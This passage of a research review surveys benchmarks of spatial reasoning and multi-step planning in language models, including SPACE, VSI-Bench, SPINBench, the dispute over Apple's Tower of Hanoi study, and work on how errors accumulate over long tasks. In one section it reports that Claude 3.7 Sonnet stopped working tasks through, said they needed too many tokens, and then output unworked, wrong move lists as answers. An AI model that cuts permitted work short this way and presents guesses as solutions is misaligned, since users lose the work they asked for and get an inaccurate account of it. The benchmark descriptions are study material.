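*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* tested the commercial models of 2024 on SPACE, a benchmark of 15 tests adapted from cognitive science. Five of the tests are about navigation. The model first sees a walkthrough of a simulated environment with landmarks. It must then judge the directions and distances between landmarks, pick the correct map from four, retrace the route, and find a shortcut that the walkthrough did not show.

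The researchers presented these tests in three formats: first-person images, an overhead map of the 2.5-metre square around the model, and the same map in text characters. The table shows GPT-4o's scores. Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests and about zero on the last two, where a roundabout route loses points.

| Test | First-person images | Map as image | Map as text | People, first-person images |
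|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging direction | 32.0 | 29.5 | 28.7 | 82.8 |
| Judging distance | 36.5 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 83.2 |
| Picking the right map | 33.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 96.6 |
| Retracing a route | 6.6 | 23.6 | 27.5 | not tested |
| Finding a shortcut | 6.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 | not tested |

With the overhead map, the model doesn't have to interpret perspective, and the text version needs no vision. Both helped GPT-4o retrace routes and find shortcuts, but its judgements of direction stayed close to chance, so poor vision can't be the main reason for that weakness. People found the text version harder, and their score on direction fell to 66.7%, still more than twice GPT-4o's.

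The other ten tests mostly involve smaller objects and patterns. On these, GPT-4o averaged 40.1% with images and 65.2% with text. The gap is partly because some of the text versions are easier. Mental rotation, for example, uses flat grids of characters in text and three-dimensional shapes in images. In text, GPT-4o slightly outscored people at finding target symbols among distractors (98.8% to 96.0%). It did much worse at imagining the view from another position, scoring 26.5% with images and 55.5% with text, while people scored 80% and 75%. No newer run of SPACE appears to have been published either, so its results don't show how the models of 2026 would do.

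### VSI-Bench: remembering a room from a video

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices and factories. Some questions are about measurements, such as the size of a room or the distance between two objects. Others involve counting objects, comparing distances, judging directions, planning a route, or remembering the order things appeared in.

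A numerical answer can earn partial credit. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y$ the true value, the score is

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\, 0.55,\, \dots,\, 0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y} < 1 - \theta\right).$$

An answer's score is the share of ten increasingly strict limits on error that it meets. If the true distance is 5 metres and the model answers 4.4, the error is 12%. That is within the eight limits from 50% to 15% but exceeds the 10% and 5% limits, so the answer scores 0.8.

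People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points above the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored between 94% and 100% on questions about layout and order of appearance. The gap was much smaller on questions about measurements, which people also find hard to judge by eye.

Yang and colleagues manually reviewed 163 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers, using the model's explanations. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning and the rest to problems with vision or language. In one case, the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and the model answered that a person walking from the door to the bed would turn right to face the window. The correct answer was left. The model had treated the window as being to the right of the bed from any position in the room, not just from the camera's. The percentages are only a rough guide, because a model's explanation may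 not describe how it reached its answer.

Yang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark the objects from a video on a 10 × 10 grid. The model got the distance between objects right to within one square 64% of the time when they were close together, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they were further apart. They concluded that the model formed a series of local maps without combining them into one map of the whole space.

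Drawing a map before answering raised the model's accuracy from 46% to 56% on one type of question, judging which objects are closer together. Accuracy reached 66% when the researchers supplied the correct map, and 78% when that map had a finer grid. A better map would therefore have prevented many errors, but the model still made mistakes with a correct one. Asking it to think step by step without a map lowered its average across the benchmark by about 4%.

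### Answering without watching the video

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) later found that models could learn to answer many VSI-Bench questions without seeing the videos. They trained a text-only model on part of the benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest, and its score rose from 24.7% to 42.7%. A model can learn patterns in the answers. For example, more than half the counting questions have the answer "2", and dishwashers are nearly always about the same size.

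This matters most for models trained on similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent gain in spatial ability may have come from better guessing. They then removed 54% of the test questions to make a fairer version. On this version, the trained model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video, but only from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The two versions have different mixes of questions, so their scores aren't comparable.

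General-purpose models have improved on the original test but remain well below the human score of 79%. The first three rows of this table come from *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) and the last two from *Space-X* (2026).

| System | Average (%) | Route planning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49.1 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.7 | 46.8 |
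| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with Space-X | 66.4 | 87.5 |

Space-X is software that picks out the useful parts of a video, tracks objects and events across frames, and turns that record into explicit spatial relations. In effect, it builds part of the map for the model. It raised route-planning scores by 34 points but did not improve estimates of object size, which need no map of the room.

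Small models trained for spatial tasks score about as high. *SpatialDuet* (2026) lists two at 67.5%, one of them from the Cambrian-S family. The shortcut problem makes such scores hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues found that Cambrian-S scored only 19.2 points higher with the videos than without them.

No VSI-Bench score was found for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is a different test in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), with 500 questions about 20 scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.8% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, a difference of only 12 questions. GPT-6 Astra's scores varied widely across spatial skills, from more than 90% on depth, height and relative position to 50.0% on translation (movement from one place to another) and 27.4% on distance.

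Newer models still struggle to combine local views into a whole. *GST-Bench* (2026), which tests awareness of a whole space from video, found that models trained for physical environments shared this weakness with the general-purpose models they were built on. The paper suggests that the added training focuses on nearby objects and what can be done with them, and neglects long-term spatial memory.

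### SPINBench: taking another viewpoint

Combining views requires knowing how a scene would look from somewhere else. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) divides this ability into seven groups of tasks, with 2,739 test items. In the easier groups, a model must recognise an object from a new angle, say which of two objects is in front, or tell which way something has moved or turned. In the hardest group, it is shown a table with several objects and must determine how they would appear from the left or from behind.

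Zhang and colleagues tested 43 models. People got 91.2% right, while the models showed what the researchers call a strong egocentric bias, a tendency to answer from the camera's viewpoint even when the question specifies another. For example, one task gives the model two photographs of a person who has turned their head. The model has to say which way the person turned, first from the viewer's perspective and then from the person's own. For someone facing the camera, the two answers are opposites.

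Some questions describe the arrangement of objects in words to test reasoning separately from vision. For example, a question may state that a clamp is in front of a marker and ask which would look closer from behind. The model can work out that the answer is the marker without the picture, but models failed on questions like this too. They also contradicted themselves when the researchers reworded a question or swapped the objects, for example by asking whether the mug is in front of the cube and then whether the cube is behind the mug. The questions that took people longest tended to be the ones models got wrong, so people and models share at least part of the difficulty.

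No later SPINBench results could be found, but two other tests give some idea of how newer models handle changes of viewpoint. One is MindCube, which shows a model a few images of a scene and asks about parts that may be hidden or seen from another angle. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.9% on a small version of MindCube, 12.3 points below a small model built for spatial tasks.

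The other test, from *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), uses text instead of images. It describes a series of turns and checks whether the model can keep track of its viewpoint. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 3 Flash got 93.2% right after two steps but only 76.7% after five, while people scored 100% throughout.

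## Late 2024 to 2025: reasoning models and the dispute over Tower of Hanoi

OpenAI's o1, released in preview form in September 2024, was the first model to do well on PlanBench. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from users and kept its design secret. Valmeekam and colleagues, who tested the model within a week of its release, guessed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it which lines of reasoning tend to succeed. They had long described language models as approximate retrievers, but they thought o1 was something new, an approximate reasoner.

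### o1 on longer and impossible problems

o1-preview had solved nearly all the plain Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of those in Mystery Blocksworld, but the Mystery wording had been public for some time, so the model might have met it in training. To check, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings and spelled out all the rules in PDDL. o1-preview still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had scored zero.

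o1-preview had more trouble with longer problems than with strange names. It solved 23.6% of 110 problems that used ordinary names but were larger than those in the standard test set, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. The amount it wrote levelled off as the problems grew, which may mean that the preview version had a cap on its reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledged that the full model might do better.

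Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview on 100 unsolvable problems, each made by adding one goal fact to a solvable problem. In the three-block example, the goal is red on yellow and yellow on blue. Adding "blue on red" makes the goal a circle, which no stack can satisfy. o1-preview correctly called 27 of the 100 problems impossible, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote out a full plan for the other 54. With random strings, it identified only 16 as impossible and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had almost never called a problem impossible, rightly or wrongly.

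Running a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, and the group spent $1,897.55 in less than a week. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on a plain problem and 111 seconds on one with random strings. The classical planner Fast Downward had solved every problem in a fraction of a second, running on a personal computer at almost no cost. A fuller follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), argued that a cheaper model paired with a checking program could sometimes match o1 for much less money. Adding a checker to o1 also improved its results.

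### Apple's four puzzles

o1 had weakened the case that language models can't plan, but its poor score on longer problems left open how far reasoning models could go. In June 2025 a team at Apple tried to find out. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue checkers, separated by an empty space, have to change places. A checker can slide forward or jump over one checker of the opposite colour. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.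 In Blocks World, the model has to interleave two stacks of blocks into one.

The main subjects were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on and off, and two DeepSeek models, R1 (which reasons) and V3 (which doesn't). Tests that needed only final answers also included OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had no tools. Each model attempted every puzzle size 25 times, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

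| Puzzle | Fewest moves at size $n$ | Where reasoning models broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks | $2^n - 1$ | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, $n$ of each colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, $n$ pairs | grows roughly in line with $n$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World, $n$ blocks | grows roughly in line with $n$ | by 30 blocks |

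Shojaee and colleagues divided the results into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones.

They also looked at what Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while reasoning. On easy puzzles it often found the right answer early, then went on trying wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the right answer only after many wrong attempts, and beyond a certain difficulty it never found one.

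Two further findings drew most of the attention. First, the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, though most had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. Second, the models still failed at about the same sizes even when given the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them.

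### The arithmetic of Tower of Hanoi

With three disks, the shortest solution takes seven moves. Three moves shift the two smaller disks to the spare peg, one moves the largest disk to its destination, and three more bring the smaller disks across on top of it. The same pattern works for any number of disks. Before the largest disk can move, the other $n-1$ have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves for $n$ disks, then

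$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down one move. The final list alone would then take up this much of the 64,000-token allowance:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000? |
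|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | no |

The token allowance also had to cover the model's reasoning. Apple prompted models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution, and a model that wrote out a 12-disk list in both its reasoning and its answer would need about 82,000 tokens. According to Lawsen, though, models working on large puzzles mostly went straight to the final list.

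### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen argued that Apple had mistaken a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning. This is clearly right for 13 or more disks, because no model could have fit a correct answer within the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

But the models had already failed at 7 to 9 disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move came early, typically around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within the first hundred or so of 1,023 with 10. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested instead that the models were ending their answers early. In one output, a note that the pattern continues was followed by "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

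Lawrence Chan, who repeated part of the experiment for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), saw something similar. With 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list of moves without working it out. This is a good explanation for the fall in reasoning effort. It also accounts for early mistakes on large puzzles, since a list produced this way could go wrong anywhere. It doesn't explain the failures at 7 and 8 disks, where Chan reported no such refusals.

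Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether length alone explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the previous one had ended. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. It also wrote less reasoning per request once the puzzle was too hard, even though each request asked for only a short answer. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. They rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

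Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, asked models for one move at a time. Their software kept track of the disks, blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after every turn. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they tended to get stuck in loops. The evidence is limited because the models weren't in reasoning mode and Su and colleagues ran each test only once. Working in stages may also make the task harder, because a model that starts in the middle has to work out where it is in a familiar pattern that it could follow from the beginning if it wrote the full list.

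Output limits therefore explain the failures on the largest towers, and the models' tendency to avoid writing out long lists of moves probably explains many of the failures from 9 disks up. Neither explains why the models have trouble with 7 and 8 disks.

Another possibility is that models have the right method but occasionally make errors in applying it. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling causes these errors. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When they turned the randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, it did slightly worse, scoring zero at 8 disks instead of 18.2%. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that an accumulation of small errors fitted the collapse on a 10-disk puzzle with shuffled labels,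 without assuming a breakdown in reasoning.

### River crossings with no solution

The most embarrassing objection for Apple was that some of its River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The larger puzzles used a boat that held three people, which cannot get six or more pairs across. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had marked models down for failing to solve these puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a boat for four or more people can take any number of pairs across, while a boat for $k$ people, with $k$ at most three, can take at most $2k-1$ pairs.

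That may not have happened. The paper's main text describes a boat that holds three, but a reader of Chan's post noticed that the appendix seems to use that size only for puzzles with up to five pairs. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading, and that Apple might have used a larger boat without reporting it. Either way, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, but replied that their conclusion stood because most of the failures began at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

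The reply is fair but limited, since only particular models turned out to have the weakness. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues restricted the test to solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably took 100 pairs across, which can need about 200 crossings. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those puzzles are short but have few safe moves, so the number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

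Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves of a 5-disk tower but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. They suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles might be rare on the web, and so seldom included in training data. Chan replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, and that the tower needs a fixed routine while the crossing needs a search through many possibilities.

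Chan found some support for Apple's view, however. Models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when it was called by its usual names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when it was framed in terms of actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the written reasoning hadn't reached it, which suggests the model was recalling a solution. The pattern resembles the Mystery Blocksworld result, though Chan was reporting an impression from reading transcripts and gave no figures.

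### Checkers and blocks

Models also failed on Checker Jumping puzzles with 24-move solutions, and neither output limits nor impossible puzzles can explain those failures. This is the least disputed of Apple's results, partly because few critics looked at it. Chan didn't try to reproduce it.

Apple also gave models the algorithm for Checker Jumping, to answer the suspicion that they had already memorized the Tower of Hanoi method. This test is less convincing than the Hanoi one. The Hanoi algorithm specifies every move, while the Checker Jumping algorithm tries each possible move in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to do all the searching, and Chan notes that the number of steps in such a search grows exponentially with the number of checkers. Failure on this puzzle therefore doesn't show that a model can't carry out known steps.

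For Blocks World, Lawsen objected that the prompt required the minimum number of moves, although the checking program accepted any valid solution. Finding a shortest solution is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case, so models may have wasted effort on a requirement that didn't affect their scores. The mismatch is real, but it's unclear how much it mattered, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and all of Apple's puzzles followed one regular pattern.

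### Should a program count as an answer?

Lawsen also asked models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise score. Chan noted that chatbots such as ChatGPT already come with a code interpreter, and asked why anyone should judge the model without it. He doubted that he could write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake, and said that he too would write a script. Apple's study had no human baseline.

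Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably appear in the training data, so producing one would reveal little about reasoning. They compared writing a program to using software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands.

The two tests measure different abilities, so both sides are partly right. A correct program shows that the model knows the method for Tower of Hanoi, which undercuts any claim that it doesn't understand the puzzle. Chan thought supplying the algorithm made no difference because the model already knew it. But the program doesn't show that the model can follow the method for hundreds of steps, which it failed to do. Lawsen tested only Tower of Hanoi, whose program is a few lines long and well known. He didn't test whether models could write a program for River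 Crossing, which would have to carry out a search.

Access to code tools makes a large practical difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on another task with many dependent steps. At a depth of 255, one model solved 1 problem in 100 without tools and the other solved none. With code tools, accuracy was 88%.

Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing in his paper, and the first version contained a mistake in the token calculation. The Decoder reported that he had never intended it as a serious rebuttal. Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it "an error-ridden joke" and said that people were still sharing it as if it were convincing. The paper's origins don't make its corrections wrong, and Apple conceded the points about the tallest towers and the largest river crossings in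 its own revised paper.

### A rerun with newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but dropped suddenly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

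This study shares some of the first one's problems. The token allowance didn't increase with puzzle size, and an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure. Utsho and colleagues also argue that a model that genuinely reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But by their own formula, accuracy on whole puzzles can collapse even if the model stays just as reliable on each move. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, its chance of finishing a solution of $L$ moves is about $p^{L}$, and in Tower of Hanoi $L$ roughly doubles with each added disk. A model that was right on 99.5% of moves would finish 53% of 7-disk puzzles but less than 1% of 10-disk ones.

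### GPT-5 against the classical planners

During this dispute, newer models were catching up with classical planners on a much wider range of problems. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, which Corrêa and colleagues published in 2025 and revised and retitled in 2026, compared the two on 45 newly generated tasks for each of eight puzzle types. The models had no tools and one attempt at each task, and the prompt included worked examples from other types of puzzle. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

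| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA, the standard planner in earlier studies, but lost a quarter of its successes when random strings replaced the ordinary names. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in Apple's study, lost two fifths. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%, so the strong dependence on familiar words seen in GPT-4 had nearly disappeared. Small differences in the table mean little, because each model had only one try. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random strings (39) than with ordinary names (35).

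GPT-5 and LAMA nearly tied overall, but their results differed widely on individual puzzles. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, which involves collecting tools to tighten nuts at a gate, while LAMA solved 15. GPT-5 also won by 38 to 18 in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies. Both puzzles have repetitive action patterns, which Corrêa and colleagues say suit language models. LAMA won by 34 to 14 in Rovers, where several planetary vehicles must divide the work of collecting samples and sending back data. LAMA also won by 21 to 15 in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

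The same contrast helps reconcile these results with Apple's. GPT-5's 1,729-step plan was for a puzzle in which an elevator takes passengers to their floors. The plan repeats a simple pattern, and one passenger's trip hardly affects the next, whereas every move in Tower of Hanoi depends on exactly where earlier moves left the disks.

Corrêa and colleagues also found no general tendency for models to reason less as tasks became harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when random strings replaced the names, and on some tasks it reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

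## September 2025 to 2026: how small errors add up over many steps

In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, models failed on tall towers even when Apple gave them the method. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suspected that the models had the right plan but made errors carrying it out. To test this, they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge.

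### Adding up numbers from a list

The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the model receives "river" (−17), "house" (45) and "chair" (8) in that order, it should report −17, 28 and 36. The task tests only execution, because the list provides the knowledge the model needs and the words provide the plan.

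Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones. This is a little surprising, because larger models are usually thought to do better by storing more knowledge, and this task needs none. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may do the same calculation in several internal circuits at once, so that errors cancel out. But when they imitated this by taking a majority vote over several answers from one model, they didn't get the same improvement.

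### The arithmetic of long tasks

As with the moves in Tower of Hanoi, if each step succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, a model completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. To find the length at which its success rate has fallen to $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms:

$$n \ln p = \ln s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

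| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is almost equal to $-(1-p)$, so the length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy takes a model from 69 steps to 138, and the next doubling needs only a quarter of a percentage point more. On a benchmark of short questions, this model would seem to have stalled, which is the illusion in the paper's title. Sinha and colleagues point out that METR's exponential trend in task length is compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

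The formula fits some tasks well. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, without a reasoning mode, on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. In one task, the model keeps track of seven variables through a series of shifts and arithmetic operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fitted a $p$ of 0.987, which predicts 52% success at 50 steps, close to the 55% it scored. In another task, ten parties form alliances and rivalries, and each new tie can imply others. The same model's $p$ was only 0.863, which predicts less than 50% success at five steps. A model's $p$ evidently depends on the kind of task.

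Real tasks also violate the formula's assumptions. If the model notices and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do lasting harm, the chance of a fatal mistake at each step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-c)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as making one-tenth as many mistakes. On the other hand, one mistake may make the next more likely, or a few steps may be much harder than the rest.

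### When a model sees its own mistakes

If Qwen3-32B had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would have had an 86% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Its accuracy must have fallen along the way. Sinha and colleagues thought this might have happened because the record of its earlier answers had grown long or because that record contained mistakes. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the record with different shares of wrong answers and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

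Even when the record contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. But accuracy fell in both large and small models as the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. This probably happens because training teaches a model to continue the pattern of a text, and the most plausible continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

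Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment is good evidence that errors cause further errors. But it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely got through 15 turns without a mistake, since self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake. Chapra and colleagues argue that spreading errors make $p^n$ too optimistic, but if one mistake is fatal, later ones can't lower the success rate further. Self-conditioning matters in tasks that allow repairs, because it makes a model less reliable when it needs to fix a mistake.

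Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, they were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, so it may make models less likely to continue a text as it stands. Also, the models' reasoning from earlier turns had been deleted, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. In models without reasoning, deleting the earlier history reduced self-conditioning, but asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

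The last experiment measured how many words models could be given at once and still add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. Reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table shows how many steps each model completed per mistake, estimated with the formula.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied steps per mistake |
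|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 |

GPT-5's implied accuracy per step is 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 99.81%. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish them, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

Addition is easier than Tower of Hanoi, however, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a model can split the list and work out subtotals separately, whereas the moves in Tower of Hanoi must be made in order. But the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

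### SokoBench: counting squares in a corridor

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, took the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and removed nearly everything that makes it hard. Each of their puzzles is a straight corridor with a player (P), one box (B) and a goal square (G):

```
########
#P  B G#
########
```

The answer here is to move right four times. The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares long and ran in four directions. Each model attempted every corridor eight times, and only the exact sequence of moves counted as correct.

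DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B did well on short corridors, but their accuracy declined beyond about 25 moves and they failed almost completely on the longest ones. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose unexpectedly at around 50 squares, and it may have memorised some of those puzzles. Unlike the models in Apple's study, these three kept writing more reasoning as the puzzles grew. On long corridors they often repeated the same thought until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

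Monti and colleagues traced most of the errors to miscounting. That makes sense, because the task involves no choice between routes, only working out how many times to move. Some answers also put the player on the goal square, as if the box weren't in the way.

A planning program helped only modestly. GPT-5-mini, the only model that could use the tools reliably, described each corridor in PDDL and passed the description to a classical planner. Its accuracy still declined with corridor length, but more smoothly. Only 7 of 320 attempts produced syntax errors. More often, the planner correctly solved a corridor of the wrong length, because the model had miscounted the squares when describing it. The model did worse on vertical corridors, which spread the map over many lines of text.

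In the January 2026 preprint, Monti and colleagues called the decline "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they instead attributed it to "non-recoverable error accumulation under single-pass autoregressive decoding", meaning mistakes that build up as a model writes its answer from beginning to end. They were right to drop the first explanation, since the corridors require almost no planning. The second is only partly convincing, because GPT-5-mini still failed when the planner produced the moves. Twenty-five moves is also not a general limit, since GPT-5, the larger model, had already produced a far longer valid plan in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

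### A few hard steps

Miscounting also explains much of the trouble with Apple's Checker Jumping puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution method for this puzzle and for Tower of Hanoi, then asked for one move at a time in separate calls, showing the model only the current position. Most models did better this way than when they wrote out the whole solution, because their earlier working could no longer mislead them. But a model that sees only the current position can't tell whether an earlier call made a mistake, a problem Pushkin and Abbé call the "no-recovery bottleneck".

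One remedy is to ask for every move several times and take a vote. In their version, voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead. If each answer is wrong with probability $q$, and all the wrong answers agree, the vote goes wrong with probability

$$\frac{q^3}{q^3 + (1-q)^3}.$$

Voting removes most occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones more common. It cuts an 8% error rate to 0.07% but raises a 60% error rate to 77%.

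In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the small reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of no more than 8% on any step. Voting works well there, and Pushkin and Abbé credit a similar method with the earlier success of Meyerson and colleagues in *Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors* (2025). In Checker Jumping, by contrast, models hardly ever failed on most steps, but on large boards they failed more than half the time on a few steps. The usual mistake was to leave one checker out of a long row of identical checkers, or add an extra one, when updating the board after choosing a move.

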